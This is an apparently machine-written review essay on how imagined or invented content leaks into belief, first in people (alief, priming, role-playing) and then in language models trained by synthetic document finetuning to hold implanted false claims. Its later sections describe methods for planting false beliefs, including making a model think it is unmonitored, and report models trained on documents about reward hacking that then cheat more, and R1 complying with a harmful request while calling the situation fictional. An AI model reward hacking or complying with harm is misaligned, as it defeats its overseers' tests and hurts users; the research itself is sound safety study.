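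A child may also be unsure about what is real, which is different from being confused. Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, point out that researchers usually let preschoolers sort things only into real and fantastical. A child who is unsure about monsters then has to guess, and experimenters count some of the guesses as confusion. Sharon and Woolley added a "not sure" option and also asked about the properties of real and fantastical beings.

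Adults show a similar reluctance about things they know to be safe. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his co-workers had people watch sugar being poured from a shop-bought packet into two clean bottles. The participants then put a "sugar" label on whichever bottle they chose and a "sodium cyanide, poison" label on the other. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle with the poison label. They knew this was foolish, and people in such studies often laugh at themselves or almost apologise.

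A follow-up by Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, changed the poison label to "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with "not" in front of a skull and crossbones. The experimenter stirred half a spoonful of sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of unsweetened fruit drink. People were still reluctant to drink from the cup with sugar from the "not poison" bottle, though less so than in the original study.

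This reluctance seems to be weak. In *Head versus heart*, Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007) described similar situations to undergraduates and to people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. Some rated how they would feel about the contaminated object, and others said how much they would pay to avoid it. People were much less likely to report any concern when asked for a price. The purchases were imagined, and someone might feel real disgust but not think it worth a dollar to avoid. Even so, someone who thought there was any chance of cyanide in a cup would pay a lot not to drink from it.

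In *Do people ever engage in “magical thinking”?* (Cognition and Culture), Pascal Boyer accepts Rozin's results but argues that no part of the mind has to hold a false belief about the drink. A word like "poison" automatically triggers a system that responds to threats. Both cups contain the same thing, so the mind's other systems give no reason to prefer either, and even a slight aversion determines the choice. The money result fits this explanation well, because a price gives people a reason to ignore the aversion.

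The label studies only partly fit the subject, since nobody asked the participants to imagine or pretend anything. But they are the clearest evidence that a claim can influence people who know it is false, and Gendler based a theory on them.

### Gendler's notion of alief

Gendler presents this theory in *Alief and Belief* (2008). One of her examples is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, thousands of feet above the bottom. Visitors who walk onto it believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't go, but many still hesitate and tremble. Gendler says they believe the platform is safe but *alieve* that they are in danger.

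An alief is a cluster of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act that tend to occur together. On the Skywalk, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and an impulse to step back. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts activates the whole cluster automatically, whether or not she is aware of it. Animals have aliefs too. A person's aliefs can agree with her beliefs, in which case nobody notices them.

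Gendler considers several ways of describing such cases without a new term. The visitors aren't deceiving others or themselves, since they readily say that the platform is safe. Doubt doesn't explain the cases either, since Charles doesn't leave the cinema thinking he was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen. Nor does forgetting. On a trip to Baltimore, Gendler borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While explaining this to him, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

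Gendler also thinks that alief is different from imagining, and uses the "not poison" label to show why. Imagining that a bottle contains cyanide means treating that as true for the moment. A person who reads "not sodium cyanide" has no reason to treat it as true, even temporarily, but the word "cyanide" still puts her off. If Gendler is right, a fictional frame gives little protection against this kind of leak, because even an outright denial doesn't prevent it.

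### Which examples of contagion still stand

Two years before she wrote about alief, Gendler sorted cases of imaginative contagion into four groups. Later research has treated these groups very differently.

The evidence that visual imagery affects later perception has become stronger. If each eye sees a different pattern, a person usually sees one pattern at a time, with the two alternating. Pearson, Clifford and Tong (2008) found that people who had imagined one of the patterns beforehand were more likely to see it first. Researchers now commonly use this method to measure the strength of mental imagery. The finding supports the idea behind Gendler's example of the person who has been imagining sheep and takes a distant rock for a ram, although imagery can influence how someone sees an ambiguous laboratory display much more easily than how they see a rock on a hillside.

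**Motor imagery.** William James thought that every thought of a movement awakens the movement itself to some degree, unless a competing thought prevents it. Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994) combined studies of mental practice and found that rehearsing a task mentally improves performance, though less than physical practice does. Mental practice is a poor example of failed quarantine, because a pianist who practises in her head wants the effect to carry over to the keyboard.

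**Fictional emotions.** Believing that a scene is fictional somewhat reduces the emotion people feel, but doesn't remove it. Sperduti and colleagues (2016) and Makowski and colleagues (2019) found weaker emotional responses when people believed that a scene had been staged with actors or special effects. Gendler may therefore go too far when she writes that the mechanisms behind emotion seem fairly insensitive to whether a situation is real or imagined, and that any difference in strength comes largely from the strength of the stimulus.

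Findings on **social priming** have held up worst. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words related to old age. Gendler quotes their paper in *Alief and Belief* to support the idea that thinking about a behaviour makes it more likely. Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with automatic timing and 120 participants, and the students did not slow down. In a second experiment, students walked more slowly only when the researchers had led the experimenters to expect it.

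Another well-known study reported that people answered 13 per cent more trivia questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication of it. The 23 laboratories that met all the requirements tested 4,493 participants and found a difference of 0.14 per cent.

Some of the results that psychologists call priming still hold despite these failures. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". But there is now little reason to think that briefly imagining a type of person makes someone behave like that type, so claims that people take on the traits of fictional characters need separate evidence.

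### Taking on a role

Actors have long said that their characters stay with them offstage. Fisher quotes Allen, a theatre student whose character had a distinctive walk and a bad attitude. Allen would notice himself walking across campus like the character and sneering at everything he saw. The writer Isaac Butler recalls staring at a dormitory wall for hours after performances, trying to return to normal. *The Imagination Box* (Liao and Doggett, 2014) quotes a friend of Jim Carrey, who said that Carrey stayed in character for all but two of the 85 days he spent filming *Man on the Moon*. Afterwards he had a hard time shaking off Tony Clifton, one of the personalities he had been playing.

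These are anecdotes from people with reasons to tell a dramatic story about their work. They also can't separate the effects of the role from those of other things in the actor's life at the time, such as exhaustion and irregular sleep. Players of live-action role-playing games, who may stay in character for a whole weekend, use the word "bleed" for feelings that cross between player and character. The evidence for bleed is mostly interviews and surveys. Players usually choose their own characters, so a shy person who becomes bolder after playing a bold character may already have wanted to change.

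The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Students assigned to play guards became cruel to students playing prisoners, but the experiment had no comparison group, and Le Texier (2019) used its archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to behave.

When experiments assign roles at random, participants can't choose roles that already suit them. Fisher describes Yee and Bailenson's work on the Proteus effect, in which people who control a digital character start to behave like it. Participants given a tall avatar in virtual reality negotiated more confidently afterwards, outside virtual reality, than those given a short one. Those given an attractive avatar revealed more about themselves. Yee and Bailenson (2009) tested whether this was just social priming, in which the sight of a tall figure brings confidence to mind. They found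 that playing as an avatar changed people's behaviour more than watching one did.

Self-image can change without acting out a role. Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019) asked people to rate their own traits, imagine how somebody else would respond, and then rate themselves again. Their self-descriptions moved toward their descriptions of the other person.

Readers of fiction may similarly lose themselves in a character and adopt that character's thoughts and feelings, which Kaufman and Libby (2012) call "experience-taking". A few days before the 2008 American election, they gave 82 students one of four versions of a story about a student who struggles through rain and long queues to vote. The story was told in the first or third person, and the character attended either the readers' own university or a different one. Of those who read the first-person story about a student at their own university,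 65 per cent later reported voting, compared with 29 per cent of those who read the first-person story about a student from elsewhere.

The difference of 36 points is very large for a short story. But if the four groups were about equal, each had only around 20 people, so the result depends on roughly seven extra voters. Chance could move the difference by almost 30 points either way. The experiment also compared two stories, so it doesn't directly show how readers of either differ from people who read no story. Kaufman and Libby's other experiments give their explanation some support. In one, students who read in a cubicle with a mirror, which reminded them of themselves, took on less of the character's experience.

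Pretending to hold an opinion can also change what a person really thinks. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do a dull task, then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. When the students later rated how enjoyable the task was on a scale from −5 to 5, the average was 1.35 for those paid one dollar, −0.05 for those paid twenty, and −0.45 for those who had told nobody anything. The usual explanation is that people with little excuse for saying something false come to believe it, because that makes them less uncomfortable about having said it.

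A large replication of a related experiment supports the change in attitudes but not the explanation for it. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) worked with 39 laboratories and 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote an essay arguing against their own view. Their attitudes moved toward the essay, compared with those of people who wrote about something neutral. Whether the writers felt free to refuse made no detectable difference, although the discomfort theory predicts that it should. Perhaps people find their own arguments persuasive. Neither experiment had a fictional frame that everyone shared, and Festinger and Carlsmith's students were lying to someone who didn't know it.

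Children's tastes can also follow a character's. In an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, described by Gizmodo, children chose between white chocolate powder flavoured with lemon and a brown powder of bitter valerian root. Some first heard a story about a mouse that hates sour white "hemlock" and loves brown "maple sugar". Of those children, 67 per cent preferred the valerian, compared with 13 per cent of children who heard no story. This difference of 54 percentage points is much larger than the effects on factual beliefs. However, the story gave the bitter powder an attractive name, and the children may have been trying to please the adult who read it.

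The controlled experiments show that a role can alter people's behaviour and how they describe themselves shortly afterwards. The actors describe keeping a character's personality for weeks, which the experiments don't show. Fisher thinks these lasting effects have a separate cause, which is habit. Allen rehearsed the walk every day until it became a habit, and Fisher thinks habits of thought can form in the same way. This would explain why delayed contagion seems common among actors and rare among people who only read plays. Persona drift in a language model can't be a habit in this sense, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

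If habit is the cause, actors might be able to prevent contagion after a performance without holding back on stage. Fisher recommends borrowing from dramatherapy, where patients "de-role" at the end of a session by taking off a mask or saying aloud how they differ from the person they played. He offers no trial showing that this works, and a ritual at the end of a performance might do little about a habit like the walk Allen fell into on campus without noticing.

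### A belief, an alief or a state in between

Philosophers disagree about what carries over in these cases. Blaauw's reply to Gendler, *Belief and pretense*, argues that contagion should change our view of which mechanisms produce beliefs, as well as our view of imagination. If imagining something can lead a person to believe it, then imagination is a source of belief, like perception and testimony. This is plausible for someone who imagines having broken a window as a child and later thinks that it happened. It is much less plausible for the poison label, because Rozin's participants say that the bottle contains sugar and, by Gendler's account, would bet on it. If they also believed that it contained poison, that belief would affect neither what they say nor how they bet, so it would be hard to distinguish from no belief.

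Alief explains the label better, but critics doubt that it is a distinct kind of mental state. Gendler discusses the worry that it may be just an ordinary thought, feeling and impulse that happen to occur together. She replies that needing three words for something doesn't show that it has three parts, and that beliefs and desires may themselves develop out of such clusters. Her reply shows only that alief could be a single state. Boyer can explain the label experiments with a threat response alone. Liao and Doggett suggest that their warning about borderline cases may apply to alief too.

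In *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion* (2013), Schellenberg argues that imagining and believing lie on a continuum. She compares them to yellow and red, which are clearly different colours with a continuous range of shades between them. A child pretending to be a crocodile starts out knowing that her outstretched arms stand for jaws. As she becomes absorbed, she stops thinking about this, and her state of mind takes on some of the roles of belief. On this view, good actors can move quickly back and forth along the continuum.

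Liao and Doggett object, citing experiments by Golomb and Kuersten in which an adult playing with three- and four-year-olds broke the rules of the game. In one game, a blue blanket was the ocean, and the adult poured real water on it. In another, she bit into a cookie made of Playdough. The children were shocked, and one pointed out that the adult's teeth were now pink. Liao and Doggett argue that if the children had been halfway to believing the Playdough was a cookie, biting into it should have seemed natural to them.

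Schellenberg can answer that the bite may have brought a belief about Playdough back to mind, since she already says that an immersed child still believes her arms are arms and merely stops attending to that belief. But if she accepts this, it is unclear what the intermediate state adds. Liao and Doggett suggest that immersion is a matter of where people direct their attention, which would explain both the absorption and the surprise.

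They also argue that the continuum misses part of the change. A mother reluctantly joins her daughter's game of cops and robbers and is gradually gripped by it. At first she believes that she is *pretending* to be a cop, and later she imagines that she *is* a cop. What she is thinking has changed, as well as her attitude to it, and a continuum of attitudes explains only the change in attitude.

The three accounts predict different effects of reminding a person that the situation isn't real. If the person has acquired a false belief, good evidence against it should remove it. If she is immersed, a reminder should end the immersion at once. An alief should survive a reminder, and Gendler reports that people hesitate over soup in a brand-new bedpan even while concentrating fully on the thought that it is sterile. Schellenberg describes a viewer who recoils from a tiger leaping out of the screen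 and calms down as soon as she remembers that she is in a cinema. Schellenberg doesn't count this as imagining, because the viewer briefly takes the tiger to be real.

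## How training on invented documents changes what a model states as fact

Reminding a person that something isn't real helps show whether she believes it or merely reacts to it. Researchers can test language models in a similar way, and they can also choose which false claim a model learns. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which they train an existing model on machine-written documents that treat the claim as true. Some AI developers hope to use SDF for safety, for example by replacing a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon with errors, or by making a model believe that nobody is monitoring it and then seeing how it behaves.

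### How to implant a claim

One false claim used by Slocum and colleagues is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. They start by describing, over several paragraphs, a world where the claim is true. The description gives background, supporting reasons and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too many questions open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square leaves open whether a year would still be the same length. Another of their claims is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. Its description includes an invented discoverer called Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund that used the discovery to make its predictions 23 per cent more accurate.

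A language model then lists kinds of document that could contain the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises them. Slocum and colleagues usually generate 40,000 documents for each claim. At about 500 tokens each, they total 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to write.

They also tried invented conversations in place of documents. In one, a user designing a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on baking temperatures. The assistant replies that professional bakers universally recognise 450°F as the right temperature, explains that the heat produces a dark crust and a rapid rise, and recommends a real textbook, Wayne Gisslen's *Professional Baking*.

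The next step is to train a model, usually Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on the documents. This works like the model's original training. If a recipe reads "preheat the oven to 450°F", the model becomes a little more likely to write 450 in that position. During training, nobody asks the model a question about cakes or rewards it for giving the false answer.

A model trained on a single topic starts to bring it up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that had learned a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model suggested a character who is a doctor reviewing the Relyvrio results and whose sister had died of ALS. To reduce this effect, the researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the top of each invented document. The model learns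 to write about the topic when the tag is present, and the tag doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The finished model still mentions the topic somewhat more often than the original did.

A reader can pick up a false fact from one sentence in a story, but a model typically begins to state a false claim only after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents that contain it. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of more varied documents, the models gave the false answer to direct questions about as often, but they used the claim much less when reasoning about related problems.

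### Belief depth

A model that repeats "450°F" might have learned only a phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure "belief depth", or how closely an implanted claim resembles knowledge from the model's original training. They assess three things: generality (the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (the model maintains the claim when someone argues against it) and internal representation (inside the model, the claim resembles an ordinary true statement).

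They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds. Some are about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others are about slightly earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contains plausible technical errors, such as the claim that children dream in black and white. The rest, like the claim about gravity, contradict basic knowledge.

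They also compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. The other method, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights directly. It treats part of the model as a store of associations and replaces one entry, so that "the optimal temperature for baking cakes" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit is designed for short facts like this, so the researchers had to break each description into many single-sentence claims.

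#### Using the claim

To test generality, the researchers asked questions whose answers depend on the claim, without mentioning it. For the cake claim, they asked about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens. They also asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which should be higher if the ovens run hotter and wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

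Prompting and SDF did well on these tests, except on the most implausible claims, and direct editing mostly failed. For example, when asked whether a finance degree should include courses in psychology, the finetuned and prompted models recommended the courses and cited Marconi's research on Fibonacci prices. The edited model set out both sides and never mentioned her. Although the SDF training documents were all in English, models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

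Generality alone is weak evidence of belief, since a model that is simply following its prompt can pass these tests too.

#### Standing up to challenge

Claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) withstand challenge better than claims implanted by prompting. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment on abortion, with 59 per cent against. Slocum and colleagues used each method to implant the claim that it had passed by 52 to 48. They then told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The finetuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model correctly answered that it had been defeated. Across all the claims, this instruction lowered belief only slightly in finetuned models but substantially in prompted ones.

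In the four-turn debates with a second model, the finetuned Kansas model defended its claim with details from the description, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model ended by apologising and admitting that its account was "problematic". However, the opponent was weak. In the published exchange with the finetuned model, the opponent argued mainly that a 52 to 48 margin was too narrow to change the law so quickly, and never mentioned the real result. A model with a true belief should have resisted that argument too.

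Direct evidence was much more effective. When the researchers simulated a web search that returned an accurate account, the finetuned models' belief in the false one fell substantially. The original model changed its answers about as much when a simulated search returned the false account. The answers of both the finetuned and original models seem to follow whatever a search returns, so the drop in belief doesn't mean that the finetuned models had retained the accurate account.

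Extra reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and let it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. In one case about cakes, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but the answer still gave 450°F. The model switched between the true and false versions in no more than about a tenth of its reasoning. The researchers suggest that training in reasoning may not have taught models to question what they already believe, so better training of this kind might. Larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, but all the models in these comparisons are now old.

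#### How the model represents the claim

Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 ordinary questions and then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the false claim was very implausible. Since models abandon prompted claims so easily when challenged, this probe evidently can't distinguish a firm belief from a temporary one.

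A stricter version tests for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, including the implanted falsehoods with their correct labels, and tested it on the one left out. The probe caught most of the false claims, but it classified as true all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

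### Why implausible claims stay brittle

Claims that contradict basic knowledge do worse on every part of belief depth. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer is a good predictor of whether SDF will work, and by itself explains nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of the measures.

A likely reason is that basic facts have support throughout the model's original training text. Much of what a model has read about orbits and tides depends on gravity weakening with the square of distance, and 40,000 documents about a different law leave most of that knowledge in place. Far less of its reading depends on the result of one vote in Kansas. The number of different documents also matters most for implausible claims. Belief in one such claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent when Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using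 40,000 different ones.

The model trained on the false law of gravity uses that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a passage that states the law, it can identify the law as false.

It is less clear why the stricter probe can identify implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues found that it responded to ordinary signs of truth and to two unexpected ones. It rated a statement as less likely to be true if the model's activity resembled its activity for hypothetical scenarios, and as more likely to be true if the statement seemed normal. The model may therefore represent implanted claims as slightly hypothetical, which is the closest these experiments come to finding a trace of a fictional frame. But the invented documents also use words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have learned to recognise that style, in which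 case its ability to identify implausible claims has little to do with whether the model disbelieves them.

### Whether neighbouring beliefs change too

Experiments on two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, tested whether training on a false claim also changes a model's beliefs about other things that would probably be true if the claim were. The training documents gave false instructions for baking cakes, such as baking them at 450°F and using frozen butter. A probe measured the models' beliefs, with a score of 1 meaning clearly true. The score for the target claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger. Scores for statements that would become more likely if the claim were true rose by 0.27 in the smaller model but fell by 0.02 in the larger.

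The pattern was similar for two other claims. Their consequences became more believable in the smaller model each time, but the larger model showed a clear increase for only one claim, that the answers to mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The smaller model's scores also changed for statements unrelated to the claims, so some of the apparent spread may be a general disturbance of its scores. Each set had only 20 statements, so small differences are unreliable.

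The model's scores for related statements changed more when it was initially confident (scores near 0 or 1) than when it was unsure, and the confident scores moved toward the middle. Some of this could be regression toward the mean, the artefact that Pezdek and Eddy suspected in studies of imagined childhood events. But unrelated statements showed no such pattern, which suggests that the training had a real effect.

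This is consistent with the finding that implausible claims are hard to implant, because a claim's score can rise a lot and still end up fairly low. In the larger model, the score for the cake claim rose by 0.38 but only reached 0.47, so the model still didn't accept it. The score for a claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet rose by only 0.09, from 0.85 to 0.94.

Training on false claims also made true and false statements in general harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the average gap between their scores shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematical problems reduced it to 0.75. Training on an unfamiliar kind of text may therefore be enough to narrow the gap, even if the text isn't false.

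Evidence on behaviour is also mixed. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) used SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the attitudes that models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. By contrast, training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did change how models behaved in a task that measured gender bias.

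Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims affected practical tasks, but those tasks depended on the claims. A model has to choose a temperature to set a smart oven to bake a cake, whereas a fact about factory farming may not determine what to do in an unrelated task.

Documents about the model itself seem to affect behaviour more readily. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing whether Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to cheat by getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The documents contained no examples of cheating, but they made some models cheat more often and others less often. Hu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were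 supposed to follow. Models given identical training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. Such documents may have more influence than facts about bakeries because a description of how "Claude" behaves directly guides the model's own next action.

### Learning about events that never happened

Most SDF experiments replace something the model already knows. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) instead studies how models learn facts about invented events. A language model first invents a brief event, then lists its people, places and other details. It uses these to write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Finally, it writes questions about the facts in each document.

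Some questions are easy to guess without reading the invented document. To find them, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had the same model answer each question with and without the document. Their multiple-choice tests used only questions the model couldn't answer without the document, so a correct answer has to come from the invented text. This filter serves the same purpose as the comparison group in an experiment on readers.

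They then trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 per cent invented documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text. The models became better at answering questions about the events and at predicting the text of documents they had not seen. When half or more of the text was invented, the models appeared to memorise the documents word for word without learning facts they could use elsewhere.

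Training on the plain lists of facts improved the answers least, although the lists state the facts most directly. Varied documents worked better, which agrees with what Slocum and colleagues found about paraphrases.

However, some results suggest that the models had learned what the invented documents were generally like rather than the individual facts in them. For example, a model might guess better because it has learned what sort of names the document writer tends to invent. Holding back every document about some events helps to check for this, because a model can't learn facts about events it has never read about.

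These experiments measure learning, but they can't show whether a model believes the events happened. A model may answer correctly only because it knows the story, as a reader knows the plot of *Hamlet*.

### False testimony and fiction

SDF has a similar limitation as evidence about imagination, because its documents present their claims as true. A reader of "The Kidnapping" knows she is reading a story, whereas the model is trained on textbooks, news reports and academic papers that all give 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, without being told to imagine or pretend anything. A person who read the same documents would have good reason to believe them.

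On its own, SDF resembles false testimony more than fiction. It shows that training can make a model treat a false claim as true, but it can't show that quarantine has failed, because the model had no reason to quarantine the claim. A closer test of fiction needs documents labeled as false, or training in which the model is told to pretend, and Slocum and colleagues tried both.

The documents in FictionalQA are invented, but they have no fictional frame either. A model wrote them as news and encyclopedia entries about events that never happened, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues deliberately avoided science fiction and fantasy.

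### Whether the model has only learned when to repeat the claim

Critics of SDF doubt that it changes what a model believes. They compare the model to a Soviet Communist Party member who had learned everything in *Pravda* and repeated it when required. Such a person might answer every question as the Party wanted without believing any of the answers. A model might likewise learn that 450°F is the expected answer in certain settings while keeping its original knowledge of baking.

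Supporters reply that SDF trains the model to predict documents, not to give the expected answers in conversation, yet the claim then appears in conversations, computer code and other languages without further training. This is a good reply to the idea that the model has learned a fixed response to particular questions, but it doesn't rule out a broader habit of going along with the documents.

Direct questions can't show whether a model believes what it says, because a model that is only pretending gives the same answers. In one replication, a model with no extra training was told to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. It scored 100 per cent on all four of the usual measures of belief.

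Slocum and colleagues looked for tests that a model would fail if it were only pretending to believe a claim. A model told to pretend often abandoned the false claim when it was also told to examine its own reasoning critically, while finetuned models mostly kept it. In the honey experiment, however, similar instructions to be critical made almost no difference to the pretending model. The result seems to depend on the wording of the instructions or the choice of claim.

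Another test puts models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm, on the assumption that a model trained to avoid harm would stop pretending and answer truthfully. The pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the finetuned model did, for both the technical errors and the events before the end of the training data. This is better evidence of belief, but models don't always drop a pretence to prevent harm. The reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request in one test while writing in its reasoning that the situation was fictional.

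Slocum and colleagues also tried telling models about SDF. Before implanting the claims, they trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining the method. For others, they put the article in the prompt. Neither group believed the claims any less. When asked what false information they had recently learned, models sometimes named the implanted topic, but they did so about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned. The topic seems to be prominent to the models, but they don't seem to recognise it as false.

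A more demanding proposal is to teach a model 100 false claims, train it to identify 50 of them as false, and see whether it can then identify the other 50. If it can, it must have kept information that separates the false claims from the rest of what it knows. The stricter probe of Slocum and colleagues is a simple version of this test. It found no such information for the most plausible events, so the comparison with the Party member has little support in those cases. The comparison has more support for a claim like the false law of gravity, which the probe can identify and which the model uses in one task and rejects in another.

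## Whether a trained model still tells real things from invented ones

The tests so far examine what a model does with the claim in its training documents, but those documents might also change how the model judges things they never mention. For example, after training on 10,000 invented articles about one subject, a model might be more likely to believe that an invented river exists. Sutradhar and Roger tested for this by asking models whether various things are real.

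### The real-or-fictional test

They asked questions such as "Is orrenite real or fictional?" and began the answer for the model with the words "It is". From the probabilities that the model gave to "real" and "fictional" as the next word, they calculated its confidence that a thing X is real:

*p(X) = P("real") ÷ [P("real") + P("fictional")]*

If "real" has a probability of 0.6 and "fictional" has 0.2, then p is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Sutradhar and Roger averaged p over three wordings of the question and three settings for the model's instructions. They then calculated what they call reality separation:

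*reality separation = average p for real things − average p for fictional things*

A score of 1 means the model separates real things from invented ones perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't separate them at all. The subtraction cancels any general tendency to answer "real".

One version of the test uses 24 things from famous fiction, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader. Another uses 24 newly invented things, such as the mineral orrenite and the Casparian Prize, that were not in any model's training data. Both versions pair each invented thing with a real one of the same kind, so Hogwarts goes with Eton College, Darth Vader with the actor Alec Guinness, and orrenite with the mineral olivine.

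| Fictional things | Model | Confidence that real things are real | Confidence that fictional things are real | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inventions | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| New inventions | Ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| New inventions | SDF with a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | Ordinary SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
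| Famous fiction | SDF with a tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

The figures for ordinary SDF are averages over 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Sutradhar and Roger trained each copy on 10,000 documents about a different false fact.

On the new inventions, ordinary SDF reduced reality separation from 0.938 to 0.620. Nearly all of the drop came from the models' confidence that invented things are real, which rose from almost nothing to an average of 0.343. Their confidence that real things are real stayed about the same. The 0.343 average is still on the "fictional" side, but it could include a few invented names that the models rated as certainly real.

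The test offers no way to answer "not sure", a weakness Sharon and Woolley also found in studies of preschoolers. Few people write about many real minerals, so the original model can't know that orrenite doesn't exist. It probably answers "fictional" because the name is unfamiliar. SDF documents present many unfamiliar names as real, such as the discoverer Elena Marconi, so training on them may weaken the model's tendency to call unfamiliar things fictional. That would be less serious than a general inability to tell fact from fiction.

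The results for famous fiction support this reading. Separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, presumably because the model's original training text repeatedly identifies Hogwarts as fictional. The false law of gravity was hard to implant for much the same reason.

Some of the fall might be unrelated to falsehood, since training on mathematical problems also made a small Llama model worse at separating true statements from false ones. Sutradhar and Roger did not include a model trained on a similar number of documents about real things. That comparison would show how much of the change comes from the style of the documents.

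### Putting the claim in a tag

Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted a way to implant beliefs without a new training run for every claim, which ordinary SDF needs. They wanted one model that would accept any claim placed in a tag, the labelled slot in its prompt. In training, each document followed a tag containing its claim. One tag contained the claim that the Juno spacecraft had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone in December 2026, and the document after it was a lament titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot". They trained the model to predict the document but not the tag.

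This arrangement could also act as a quarantine. In ordinary SDF, nothing in the prompt indicates that the Red Spot has vanished, so the model can predict the documents well only by storing the claim in its weights. When a tag states the claim, the model can get it from the tag instead. Ideally, it would learn only a conditional rule, roughly "if the tag states something, write as though it were true", and would behave as before without the tag. A leak would mean that the model treated the claim as true even without the tag. Nichols and Stich's pretender relies on a similar conditional about the tea party.

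When tested without the tag, the tagged model kept a reality separation of 0.842 on new inventions. Its confidence in inventions was only 0.116, even though it had trained on nearly 500,000 documents covering 1,025 false facts, about 50 times as many documents as each ordinary SDF model.

The result can't be attributed to the tag alone, because the model's training also included ordinary material. About 6 per cent of the examples were conversations. Many of these were everyday requests with the original model's answers, and they came with no tag, an empty tag or a tag stating something irrelevant. They taught the model to answer as before unless a tag contained a relevant claim. Sutradhar and Roger also included documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that the text after it was false.

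Training on the documents alone made the claims leak badly. With no tag in the prompt, the rate of belief in false facts was 0.56 at the lowest of three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher two. With the tag, these models reached 0.57 at best, so the tag seems to have made little difference. The comparable figure for ordinary SDF models was 0.10, presumably for false facts that those models had not learned, since an SDF model states its own false fact without any tag.

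A low learning rate also matters. Sutradhar and Roger compared three rates when choosing one for their main model. The model accepted tagged claims equally well at all three, but only the lowest rate left its beliefs unchanged when the tag was absent.

### Following the tag without adopting the claim

Sutradhar and Roger wanted the tagged model to state the claim without citing the tag. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

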